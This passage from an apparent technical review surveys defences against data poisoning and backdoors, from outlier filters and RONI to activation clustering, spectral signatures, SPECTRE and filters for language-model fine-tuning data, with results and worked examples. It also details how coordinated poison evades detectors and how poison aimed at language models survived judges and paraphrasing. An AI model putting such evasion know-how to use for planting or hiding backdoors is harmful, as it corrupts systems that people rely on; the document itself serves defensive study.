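| 40% | 92.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 73.8% |
| 60% | 92.4% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 72.8% |
| 70% | 91.4% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% |

The filter helped most when the attack was severe, though it never came close to the accuracy of a model trained only on clean data. With 10% of devices compromised, it did worse than no defence. A likely reason is that wrongly rejecting an honest device discards all 50 of its examples, and the researchers warned that false positives do more harm when groups are large. The results at high levels of compromise were also inconsistent. When each device sent 100 examples, the filter stopped helping once half the devices were compromised.

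The filter also needs a fairly large set of trusted clean examples. With 1,000 training examples, 200 of them poisoned, it did better than no defence only when it had at least 120 trusted examples, and it approached perfect detection at 280. In a second test, on handwritten digits, 90 trusted examples were enough for a large improvement, but the whole training set had only 120 examples. A defender in that position might do nearly as well by training on the trusted examples alone.

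For defenders without trusted data, the researchers proposed splitting each group at random between a training set and an evaluation set. When testing a group, the defender must leave it out of both sets, because any poisoned examples left in the evaluation set would distort the measured effect of removing the group. In a small simulation, poison moved a classifier's boundary from its true position at 0 to 2.84, and removing the poison from the training set brought it back to −0.20. But measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78%, because the evaluation set still contained poisoned examples with false labels, and the better model's correct predictions on them were counted as errors. When those examples were removed too, measured accuracy rose to 93% and the filter correctly identified the source as compromised.

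That simulation was the only test of the version without trusted data. Both versions also assume that the attacker controls only some of the sources and cannot forge the records of origin. An attacker with many accounts could put a little poison in each, so removing any one group would barely change accuracy. Baracaldo and colleagues treated sources as independent and left colluding sources to later work.

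## Removing outlying examples before training

When poisoned examples come from many accounts, or nobody recorded where the data came from, the defender has only the examples themselves to examine. Sanitisation means removing or correcting suspect examples before the final training run. Most methods look for outliers, on the theory that poisoned examples resembling clean ones will barely change the model, so an attacker has to add unusual ones to do damage. This works well against attackers who ignore the filter, but much less well against those who plan for it.

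### The filter and five ways to score an example

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, define the procedure for a training set D that contains both clean and poisoned examples:

1. Fit a detector to D. This produces the detector's parameters β, such as the average of each class.
2. Give each example a score s_β(x, y), which is higher for more unusual examples.
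3. Discard the examples whose scores reach a threshold τ_y. The defender sets this separately for each class, for instance to remove the highest-scoring 5%.
4. Train the model on the rest, D_san = {(x, y) in D : s_β(x, y) < τ_y}.

The defender usually has no clean data to fit the detector to, so the poison affects β as well as the model.

Koh and colleagues tested five detectors. In the table, μ_y is the centroid of class y (the average of its feature vectors), and μ₊ and μ₋ are the centroids of the two classes.

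| Detector | Score | What it assumes about poison |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid distance | ‖x − μ_y‖ | It lies far from the rest of its class |
| Slab | Absolute value of (μ₊ − μ₋) · (x − μ_y) | It is unusual along the line joining the two centroids |
| Loss | loss(model_θ(x), y), with θ trained on all of D | A model trained on everything fits it badly |
| Singular-value decomposition (SVD) | ‖(I − VVᵀ)x‖, where the columns of V are the main directions of the data | It lies outside the few directions that describe the clean data |
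| Nearest neighbours | Distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour in D | It is isolated |

The centroid and slab detectors need little computation, only averages and one score per example. The loss detector requires an extra training run. Some regression methods repeat the loss test during fitting, which makes it part of the learning algorithm. The SVD detector factorises the whole table of features, and a simple nearest-neighbour search compares every pair of examples, or about 312 million pairs for 25,000 film reviews. All five detectors can also score a neural network's activations instead of the raw features.

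### A worked example

Suppose a spam filter uses two features, the number of suspicious words and the number of links. Four legitimate messages have the values (1, 2), (3, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 3). A fifth legitimate message, a newsletter full of links, has (2, 8). Four spam messages have (8, 3), (10, 3), (9, 2) and (9, 4). The attacker adds a message at (8, 2) labelled "legitimate".

A support vector machine trained on the clean data classifies a new message at (7, 3) as spam, but adding that one poisoned message to the training data makes it classify the new message as legitimate.

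The centroid of the six messages labelled legitimate is now (3, 3), and the spam centroid is (9, 3). The newsletter is √(1² + 5²) = 5.1 from the legitimate centroid, and the poison is √(5² + 1²) = 5.1 from it. For the slab, the centroids differ by 6 in suspicious words and 0 in links, so each score is 6 times the difference between a message's suspicious-word count and 3. That gives 6 for the newsletter and 30 for the poison. The table also lists the other three scores. Because the data set is so small, SVD uses one main direction and nearest neighbours uses k = 2.

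| Message labelled legitimate | Centroid distance | Slab | Loss | SVD | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score among the four ordinary messages | 2.2 | 12 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Newsletter (2, 8) | 5.1 | 6 | 0 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| Poison (8, 2) | 5.1 | 30 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

If the defender discards the highest-scoring message, only the slab reliably removes the poison. SVD and nearest neighbours remove the newsletter instead. The nearest-neighbour detector misses the poison because its formula counts neighbours of either class, and the poison has close neighbours among the spam. The loss detector gives no information because the support vector machine can separate the two labels perfectly, even with the poison included, so every message has zero loss.

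The slab defence works best here because the poison lies along the line between the centroids. It would miss a message that was extreme in another direction, so defenders often combine it with a centroid-distance filter.

### RONI and relabelling

RONI, short for "reject on negative impact", measures how an example affects the model instead of how unusual it looks. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) introduced it after demonstrating an attack on SpamBayes, a popular spam filter. The attack used emails containing tens of thousands of common words. The filter learned these emails as spam, so it began to treat ordinary words as evidence of spam. When such emails made up 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

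To test a candidate email, RONI does the following:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from the training pool.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the candidate.
3. Count how many more validation messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat with five different draws, and reject the candidate if the average harm is large.

Nelson and colleagues tested this defence on several versions of the dictionary attack and on 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack email reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between the two caught every attack email without flagging any of the ordinary spam.

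These emails were easy to detect, though. In one test they made up 2% of the messages but contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail, so a simple length check might also have caught them. RONI failed against a focused attack, in which the attacker tries to block one expected email, such as a competitor's bid. The attack harms a message that has not arrived yet, so the damage does not show up in the validation messages.

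RONI therefore assumes that a poisoned example does visible harm by itself on messages the defender already has, and that those messages are mostly clean. Nelson and colleagues drew them from the ordinary training pool, whereas Koh and colleagues describe RONI as using trusted data, which would be safer. Each candidate needs at least five small training runs, so screening 10,000 emails takes at least 50,000 runs. That is feasible for a filter that counts words but not for a model that takes hours to train.

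Relabelling keeps every example but corrects labels that disagree with those of nearby examples. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) find each example's k nearest neighbours and the most common label among them. If the fraction of neighbours with that label is at least η, a threshold between 0.5 and 1, they assign the label to the example. In the worked example with k = 3 and η = 0.5, the poison's three nearest neighbours are all spam, so its label changes to "spam". The newsletter's three nearest neighbours are all legitimate, so it keeps its label, as do all the other messages.

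Relabelling was tested on linear classifiers trained on 100 examples each, after an attacker had flipped 20% of the labels. Without a defence, the flips multiplied the error rate by 2.8 on breast-cancer data, 6.0 on handwritten digits and 4.5 on spam. With relabelling, the error was close to its level before the attack on the cancer and spam data, and slightly higher on the digits. When there was no attack, relabelling increased the error a little, probably by changing some correct labels where the classes overlap.

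Relabelling assumes that the nearest neighbours of a flipped example mostly have correct labels. This suits attacks that flip labels far from the boundary between classes, where flips do the most damage. It would work less well if the attacker flipped a whole group of neighbouring examples, a case the researchers left to future work. The defender also needs a small trusted set to choose k, the number of neighbours. A large k worked better under heavy poisoning, and a small one when there was little or none. Relabelling requires only a nearest-neighbour search, with no retraining.

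### How much damage can get past a filter

Testing a defence against known attacks cannot rule out a more damaging one. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculated an approximate upper limit on the damage that any attack of a given size could do when the defender removes outliers and then trains a linear classifier. They measured the amount of poison relative to the clean data, so ε = 0.3 means 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, or 23% of the combined set.

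Let F be the set of all possible examples that would pass the filter, and n the number of clean examples. Since losses are never negative, adding the poison's loss to the clean loss can only increase the total:

test loss ≈ (1/n) · clean training loss ≤ (1/n) · (clean training loss + loss on poison in F)

The defender's training makes the right-hand side as small as it can, and the attacker chooses poison to keep that minimum as large as possible. The worst case is

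M = maximum over poison in F of [minimum over θ of (1/n) · (clean training loss + loss on poison)]

Finding M directly would mean searching through every combination of poisoned examples. The calculation becomes manageable if one fixes the model first. Against a fixed θ, the worst possible poison is many copies of whichever example in F has the highest loss. So for every θ,

M ≤ U(θ) = average clean loss + ε · (highest loss on any example in F)

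The researchers then search for the θ with the lowest U. For example, suppose some model has an average clean loss of 0.02 and a loss of at most 0.2 on anything that can pass the filter. With ε = 0.3, the bound is 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08. Finding one such model is enough to guarantee that the defender's total loss will be at most 0.08, because the defender's training minimises that loss.

The bound assumes that the training set is large enough for training and test losses to be close, and that clean outliers have so little influence on the model that filtering them out does not matter. Calculating it also requires clean data and a convex loss, one with no misleading local minima. The bound is therefore useful for comparing defences at the design stage, but it does not guarantee the performance of a deployed system.

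Steinhardt and colleagues applied it to a filter that combined centroid distance with the slab. They first gave this filter the true class centroids, which a real defender would not know. MNIST-1-7 contains handwritten ones and sevens, Dogfish contains photographs of dogs and fish, and IMDB contains positive and negative reviews.

| Data set | Features | Poison relative to clean data | Error without poison | Error under attack, true centroids | Error under attack, centroids from poisoned data |
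|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 784 | 30% | 1% | At most 4%, with a bound of 7% | 40% |
| Dogfish | 2,048 | 30% | 1% | At most 4%, with a bound of 10% | 22% |
| IMDB | 89,527 | 3% | 12% | 23% | Not tested |

When it used the true centroids, the filter protected MNIST-1-7 against a large amount of poison, but a tenth as much nearly doubled the error on IMDB. The images of ones and sevens form two compact groups that are far apart, so an image that passes the filter with the label "1" cannot do much harm. The IMDB reviews differ in which of tens of thousands of words they use, and most of those words are irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film. A filter loose enough to keep ordinary reviews therefore also gives the attacker many harmful examples to choose from.

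A rough calculation shows that poisoned examples can shift a class average further when the data has more features. Suppose a class has 10,000 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. A typical clean example then lies about √10,000 = 100 from the centroid, so the distance threshold has to be at least that high. A poisoned example can lie that whole distance away in one direction, where clean examples usually vary by only about 1. If 3% of the class consists of poisoned examples placed this far out in the same direction, the class average shifts by 3. With 100 features, the same attack would shift it by only 0.3. The slab limits such shifts only along the line between the centroids.

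### Why a filter fitted to poisoned data is weaker

A defender without trusted data must calculate the centroids from the poisoned training set, and the last column of the table shows the effect. The error on MNIST-1-7 rose to 40%, although the bound with true centroids was 7%.

The worked example shows the same problem on a small scale. Without the poison, the legitimate centroid would be at (2, 3.2) instead of (3, 3). The poison would then be 6.1 from the centroid and the newsletter 4.8, so the centroid detector would correctly discard the poison. It fails to do so because including the poison in the calculation moves the centroid towards it.

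An attacker who adds more poison can also rotate the line between the centroids. The slab then measures distance in the wrong direction, and examples far outside the clean data pass the filter. When poison was no more than 5% of the clean data, it could not move the centroids far enough to do this. Steinhardt and colleagues could still show that MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish were safe at that level.

The filter may not fully explain that. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) attacked linear support vector machines that had no filter. Poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error by only 2.4 percentage points on MNIST-1-7, compared with 31.9 points on Enron, a collection of real emails and spam.

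They traced the difference to how far apart the classes are, how widely each spreads and how much room the attacker has. The distance between the classes was 6.25 times their standard deviation on MNIST-1-7 and 1.18 times on Enron. As a share of the range open to the attacker, that distance was 0.23 on MNIST-1-7 and 0.01 on Enron. A high error rate on clean data did not by itself indicate vulnerability. On Adult, a data set for predicting income, the clean error was 21.5%, but poisoning added only 3.2 percentage points.

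A filter helps by restricting which points the attacker can add. On Enron, combining the centroid-distance and slab filters raised that last ratio from 0.01 to 0.11, but the best attack still pushed the error to 28.8%, compared with 34.8% without filtering. These measurements show a correlation, and Suya and colleagues largely left the question of cause to later work.

### Poison that works as a group

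Koh and colleagues designed three attacks to get past all five detectors. They tested each detector separately on linear support vector machines, removing 5% of each class, and judged each attack by its result against the detector that limited it most. With poison equal to 3% of the clean data, their best attack raised the error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. The filter removed more examples than the attacker had added, but most of the examples it removed were clean.

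None of the earlier attacks tested got past the filters. The filters' success against those attacks was therefore little evidence of how well they would work against an attacker who expected filtering. As with Steinhardt and colleagues' bound, the results depended on the data set. Error rose from 1% to 8% on Dogfish but barely changed on MNIST-1-7.

The detectors fail because they score examples one at a time, while the attacker can choose the examples together. Outlier detectors suit independent errors, such as faulty sensor readings, which tend to be isolated and to push the model in different directions. Poisoned examples can reinforce each other in two ways.

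If several poisoned examples lie close together, each has near neighbours, even when the whole group is far from the clean data. A nearest-neighbour detector with k = 5 cannot tell such a group from a small genuine cluster. The group can also pull one of the main SVD directions towards itself. Fitting one member also fits the others, so training is more likely to fit the group, which lowers its loss. Koh and colleagues proved that, for two-class support vector machines and logistic regression with a fixed convex filter region, grouping the poisoned examples does not reduce the attacker's influence on the model.

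Centroid distance and the slab are harder to evade this way, since a small group barely moves the average of a large class. But they only limit how far each example can lie from the centroid, so many examples within that limit can together push the model in the same direction. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, centroid distance was essential because it stopped the attacker from using arbitrarily extreme examples. The slab reduced the error by a few percentage points, while nearest neighbours and SVD gave no additional protection.

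The attacker in these tests had unusual advantages, including access to the clean training data, the test set and full details of the training procedure. The loss detector greatly reduced the damage when the defender trained with a different loss function or stopped after a single pass through the data, but these changes made little difference to the other detectors. Regularisation, which penalises large parameters to limit the influence of individual examples, was not a reliable substitute for filtering. When the defender filtered by centroid distance, stronger regularisation generally increased the error because the model could no longer fit both the poison and the clean data well.

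Filters have also performed poorly in recent tests on other kinds of data. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes a poisoning attack on malware detectors that succeeded 92% of the time on average without a defence. The success rate stayed close to that for most combinations of detector and defence. The paper notes that most defences rely on poison forming a separable, abnormal pattern. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poison in language-model training data can survive both filtering and paraphrasing, based on tests that included defenders who knew the attack's exact method and target.

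### Trusted data, stricter thresholds and robust detectors

A defender who has a trusted clean set can avoid fitting the detector to poison. The attacker then cannot shift the centroids or supply an outlying example with neighbours, because the defender measures distances only to trusted examples. In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) fitted a separate detector to the trusted examples of each class. On a spam data set, poison equal to 20% of the clean training data raised the error from 11.2% to 19.5%, and a nearest-neighbour detector brought it back to 11.4%. On handwritten digits, the same share of poison raised the error from 3.7% to 39.1%, and the detector cut it to 7.9%.

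The detector can run with little computation. Comparing each example with a random sample of 20 trusted examples, instead of all 200, still gave an error of about 12% on the heavily poisoned spam data.

These results are less impressive than they look, because the trusted set was as large as the set of clean training examples and could have replaced it. The attacks also weren't designed to avoid detection. The researchers found label flips much harder to detect than examples with extreme features.

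*SAGE* (2026) reports that other defences need from 100 verified clean examples to a fifth of the training data. De-Pois, which uses a fifth by default, needs 10,000 trusted images for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Its accuracy fell from about 0.9 to 0.7 as the trusted share shrank towards 0.5%. *SAGE* proposes also using verified examples of poison, since the investigations that confirm clean data often find poison too. This helps only if later poison resembles the poison already found. Koh and colleagues left open whether a small trusted set can stop a determined attacker without also rejecting unusual but honest examples.

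Another response is to set stricter thresholds. This restricts the attacker more but also discards more clean data, starting with rare but legitimate examples such as the newsletter. On a very large data set, even a small false-positive rate removes many clean examples. In Paudice and colleagues' digit experiment, a threshold that kept about 90% of clean examples raised the error from 3.7% to 4.4% when there was no attack.

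Strict filtering can also fail. Steinhardt and colleagues illustrated their IMDB attack with thresholds that excluded the most distant 30% of clean examples by each measure, and the poison still passed, because in a data set with so many features even typical examples are far from the centroid.

The third option is a detector that poison cannot easily distort. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, look for examples that together have an unusual influence on the model:

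1. Train the model on all the examples.
2. For each example, calculate the gradient of its loss, which shows how that example would change the parameters.
3. Find the direction in which the gradients vary most.
4. Remove the examples whose gradients lie furthest out in that direction, then train again and repeat.

Coordinating the poisoned examples helps the attacker less against this method. Poisoned examples can be placed close together so that each has near neighbours, but if they all pull the parameters in the same direction, their gradients create extra variation in that direction. The method has theoretical guarantees, which depend on the properties of the clean data. It takes more computation than filtering once because the defender has to retrain the model after each round of removals.

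On a spam data set with 1% of the examples corrupted, Sever had an error of 7.4%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the other methods tested. The error on clean data was 3%, so the remaining poison still more than doubled it. On a drug-design data set with 10% corruption, the mean squared error was 1.42, against 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 on clean data. Koh and colleagues considered Sever promising but wanted to see it tested against an attack designed to defeat it.

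## Finding poison with the help of a trained model

Detectors that work on raw features tend to miss small triggers, but a network trained on the poisoned images has to respond strongly to the trigger, or the backdoor would not work. Several filters rely on that response. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, searches its representations for signs of poison, removes the suspicious examples and trains a new network on the rest.

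### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a backdoored network gives poisoned and clean examples the same label for different reasons. It recognises an ordinary speed-limit sign by the features of speed-limit signs. It puts a stop sign with a sticker in the same class because it detects the sticker along with the features of a stop sign. That difference should show in the network's activations, so the filter works as follows:

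1. Train a network on all the data, poison included.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Take one class at a time and compress each example's activations to ten numbers, because distances are less informative when there are very many dimensions.
4. Split the class into two clusters with k-means, which looks for two centres that lie as close as possible to the examples around them.
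5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means returns two clusters even when the class is clean. Chen and colleagues' most reliable test was to train another network without the suspicious cluster and have it classify the examples in that cluster:

score = (examples that get their own label) / (examples that get the most common other label)

If the cluster consists of stop signs with stickers, a network trained without them will classify most of them as stop signs, and the score will be close to 0. In the ten classes tested, the score was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.54 for clean ones.

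Two other tests need no extra training but were less reliable. The first treats an unusually small cluster as suspicious, but a class of warning signs that was 30% poison split 29 to 71, almost the same as a clean class of handwritten fours, which split 30 to 70. The second measures how distinct the two clusters are, and the warning signs scored the same with and without poison.

When poison made up 10% of each class of handwritten digits, the clustering sorted 99.97% of the examples correctly, compared with only 58.6% for clustering the raw images. The method made no errors on traffic signs or on film reviews, where the trigger was a made-up signature at the end of the text. A person can also check the result. In the suspicious cluster of reviews labelled negative, the most common words included "good", "fun" and the signature.

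Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker to get around the method. But they tested it only on attacks that used wrong labels and a conspicuous trigger and poisoned at least 10% of the target class.

### Spectral signatures

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) looked for a single direction that separates poisoned examples from clean ones. R(x) is the network's representation of example x, and R̂ is the average representation of x's class.

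1. Train a network on all the data.
2. For one class, compute R(x) for every example and subtract R̂. This centres the representations on zero.
3. Put the centred representations into a matrix, one per row, and find its top right singular vector v. This is the direction in which they vary most.
4. Give each example the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)², its squared distance from the average along that direction.
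5. Remove the examples with the highest scores. The number removed is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects.
6. Do the same for every other class, then train a new network from scratch on what remains.

For example, suppose the network represents each photograph labelled "speed limit" by two numbers. Four clean photographs are at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the poison, a photograph of a stop sign with a sticker, is at (5, 0). The average is (1, 0). The centred representations vary most in the first number, so v is (1, 0). The poison scores 4² = 16 and the clean photographs score at most 4, so the filter removes the poison.

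Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates the two groups with few errors if their averages are far enough apart. If ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction, a sufficient condition is

‖average of clean − average of poison‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The condition requires the averages to be at least 7.7σ apart with 10% poison and at least 24.5σ apart with 1%. The filter may still work at shorter distances, but the condition shows why small amounts of poison are harder to find.

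The researchers tested the filter on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each with a small mark, to one class. Most of the attacks they reported succeeded on about 90% or more of test images with the mark. After filtering and retraining, the attacks' success rate was close to the rate on a network trained on clean data. In the worst case, the filter missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, yet the backdoor worked on only 2.0% of test images because the remaining poisoned images were too few to sustain it. The same calculation failed to detect the poison when applied directly to the pixels.

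The method discards a lot of clean data. If a defender expects 250 poisoned images and follows the algorithm exactly, they remove 375 images from each of the ten classes. At least 3,500 of the 3,750 removed images are clean, which is 7% of the original training set. In these experiments, losing those clean images had little effect on accuracy.

### Rescaling the representations

The direction in which a class varies most may be unrelated to the poison. Suppose the second number in the worked example depends on the lighting, and the photographs at (0, 1) and (0, −1) are instead at (0, 6) and (0, −6). The class now varies most in the second number, so the poison scores 0 and the filter removes the two clean photographs with unusual lighting.

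*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) deals with this by whitening the data, which rescales it so that the clean examples vary equally in every direction. In the example, the clean photographs have a standard deviation of 0.71 in the first number and 4.24 in the second. Dividing each number by its standard deviation puts every clean photograph 1.4 from the clean average and the poison 7.1 from it.

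A real defender doesn't know the clean average and spread, so SPECTRE estimates them with methods that limit the influence of outliers. Reliable estimates need a number of examples that grows with the square of the number of dimensions. The representations had 4,096 dimensions and each class only about 5,000 images, so SPECTRE first reduces the representations to their k main directions. After whitening, it scores each example h by

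τ = hᵀQh / trace(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ − I) / (‖Σ‖ − 1))

Σ is the covariance of the whitened data, poison included, and I is the identity matrix. The score depends only on the example's distance from the centre when α = 0, and only on the top direction when α is very large, as in spectral signatures. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4, which uses several directions but gives the top ones more weight. No single k worked for every attack, so SPECTRE tries many values on each class and chooses the class and k with the highest average score. It then removes examples from that class only.

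The table shows how often each attack succeeded after filtering and retraining on CIFAR-10.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 82.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 84.2% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels, one per poisoned image | 500 | 99.0% | 96.3% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| Faint periodic pattern | 500 | 97.5% | 98.7% | 97.6% | 0.4% |

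With 125 poisoned images, the two older filters made the attack more successful. They removed mostly clean images, which increased the poison's share of the class. The comparison is somewhat unfair to activation clustering, though. Hayase and colleagues specified which cluster their version should use but removed a fixed number of examples from it at random, whereas Chen and colleagues would have removed the whole cluster.

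### Nearest neighbours in representation space

A clean-label attack on one image needs no trigger, so its poison may lack the common direction that spectral signatures and SPECTRE rely on. A defender can still detect the poison by comparing its labels with those of images that have similar representations. In the earlier example, the altered photograph is labelled as a speed-limit sign, but most of the photographs with similar representations are of stop signs.

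In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) use a trained model's features to find each training example's k nearest neighbours, and delete the example if its label is not the most common one among them. Label sanitisation is similar, but it compares raw features and corrects the label instead of deleting the example. Poisoned images often lie close together and could outnumber clean images among each other's neighbours, so Peri and colleagues advise setting k to more than twice the number of poisoned images.

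With k = 5,000, the filter caught 799 of 800 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 and wrongly removed 0.6% of the clean ones. Removing the images furthest from their class average caught only 395. Against a stronger attack, in which the poison surrounds the target, the filter caught nearly all the poison but removed 4.3% of the clean images.

In both tests, the network that supplied the representations had first been trained on clean data. A network trained on the poison might learn to represent it like other images with the same label, and the poison would then pass the vote. The method therefore suits a defender who fine-tunes a network pretrained on clean data better than one who trains from scratch on suspect data.

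### What later tests found

Some attacks leave little trace in the representations. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned images had correct labels and no visible trigger. The researchers tested the spectral-signature filter on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. They specified which class was poisoned and let the filter flag 135 images, but it found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes and almost half in its best result. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that clustering also works poorly against subtle triggers, such as a single pixel in CIFAR-10 images.

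SPECTRE's results have been inconsistent too. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on backdoors in training sets that had been condensed into a few synthetic images. SPECTRE worked well in some cases, but its accuracy never exceeded 50% on STL10, another set of photographs.

Malware detection is a particularly difficult case. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2021) found such filters ineffective against clean-label backdoors. The poison consisted of harmless programs, correctly labelled as harmless, that shared a planted pattern. A likely reason is that harmless programs vary so much that a small group with something in common does not stand out.

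### When a backdoor looks like an ordinary feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that no filter can detect backdoors in general. Statistical methods for finding corrupted data require some knowledge of the clean data, for instance that it roughly follows a bell curve, and nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

They give two examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the first, they pasted hats onto some of the cats and left the labels unchanged. The trained network then tended to classify other images as cats when someone added a hat. In the second, they did not change the training data, and adding a tennis ball to a photograph was enough to make an ordinary network classify it as "tennis ball".

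A collection with many cats in hats could come from an attacker or from people who like to photograph them. If both produced the same images and labels, a filter would give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one. So every filter has to rely on an assumption about the clean data or the attack.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied activation clustering to backdoors that had arisen in networks without poisoning. The clustering scores could not distinguish sets of clean images from sets that also contained images with the triggers.

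Filters may still work despite this argument, but each one relies on an assumption that an attacker can try to violate. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE all assume that poisoned and clean examples have separable representations. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, but an attacker can use a larger object, such as a hat.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature is anything an image either has or lacks, such as a hat. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with the feature when exactly k of its training examples have it. The output measures how strongly the model favours the example's given label, and the example being tested is left out of training. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more such example:

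s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A rare dog breed is a strong feature because one more photograph of it helps the model recognise the breed, while grass is a weak feature. The formal assumption is that the trigger is stronger, by at least a margin δ, than every other feature that appears in the same number of training examples, p. The comparison applies when a fixed fraction of those p examples is in the training set.

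The trigger should be a strong feature because it has no effect on the model's output before the attack and controls it afterwards, so the output must rise steeply at some point as poison is added. If some natural feature were even stronger, it would make a better backdoor than the attacker's trigger, and a defender would have no reason to look for the trigger first. A defender might still object to deleting useful photographs that share a strong natural feature, such as tennis balls.

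To measure strength without knowing the trigger, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, usually half the images. From the results they estimated how much including each training image changes the output on every other image. The strength of the feature shared by a group G is then approximately

average over images z in G of [mean effect on z of including a member of G − mean effect on z of including any other image]

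They proved that if these estimates are accurate enough compared with δ, the group of p images with the highest value is exactly the poisoned set. This guarantee does not fully cover the filter they used, because searching every possible group is computationally intractable and p is unknown. They instead ran an approximate search for groups of several sizes, then usually removed the 10% of images with the highest scores. An image's score reflects how often the search selected it.

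The assumption can also fail. When 5% of the training set was poisoned, a random half contained so much poison that adding more barely changed the output, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on random subsets containing 30% of the data solved the problem. The researchers could diagnose it because they knew which images were poisoned, which a real defender would not know.

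The table shows accuracy on test images with the trigger added for four of the eight attacks. If the model has no backdoor, this accuracy should be close to that on clean images, about 87%. Inverse self-paced learning is an earlier filter that assumes poisoned examples do not help a model classify clean ones.

| Attack | Share of training set | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
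|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 1.5% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 20.2% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Wrong labels | 5% | 12.9% | 12.9% | Not tested | 13.6% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| Clean-label | 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 51.2% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Clean-label, with no change except the trigger | 10% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 52.3% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

Khaddaj and colleagues tested spectral signatures and SPECTRE on the same six attacks, and spectral signatures did better on all of them. Hayase and colleagues had ranked the two the other way round, so a filter's results on one set of attacks are a poor guide to its results on others. The strongest-feature filter was the only one to reach at least 83% on all eight attacks. But inverse self-paced learning did slightly better on six of them, and it doesn't require training 100,000 networks.

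### Filtering text for language models

A defender who fine-tunes a language model can use another language model to read the data. Three kinds of defence are common:

- A word-frequency test compares how often each word appears in the suspect data and in a reference set, then removes examples with words that are unusually common in the suspect data.
- A language-model judge reads each example and decides whether it looks suspicious.
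- Paraphrasing keeps every example but has another model rewrite each answer, in the hope of destroying whatever pattern carries the poison.

*Phantom Transfer* tested these on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. The poison was meant to make a model favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, though none of the examples openly praised it. The researchers trained four student models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3 and OLMo-2. They asked each model to name its favourite, wording the question in 50 different ways, and counted how often it chose the target.

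They tried 11 data-level defences, including a control that removed 10% of the examples at random. In the main comparison, the word-frequency tests and the judges caught at most 5.8% of the poison. The judge that caught the most had been given the target, an explanation of the attack and the name of the model that wrote the data. The ordinary versions did no better than chance. The word-frequency test flagged 4.1% to 5.1% of the poisoned examples and 3.6% of the clean ones, while the judge flagged at most 1.2% of the poisoned examples and 7.8% of the clean ones.

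The same filters caught several other attacks. When the poison contained a rare trigger word, both the word-frequency test and the ordinary judge found all of it. A judge told about the attack found every poisoned example in a set meant to give the model Hitler's persona and in another that used Israeli dishes. The word-frequency test found all of the Hitler set but none of the dishes set. In two further tests, a judge with the attackers' codebook removed all the examples with hidden codes and kept all the ordinary ones. These filters are useful against poison that is visible in the text or that the defender knows how to decode.

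Paraphrasing had more effect than filtering. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after training on paraphrased data, compared with the random-removal control.

| Target | GPT-4.1, control | GPT-4.1, paraphrased | GPT-4.1 Mini, control | GPT-4.1 Mini, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
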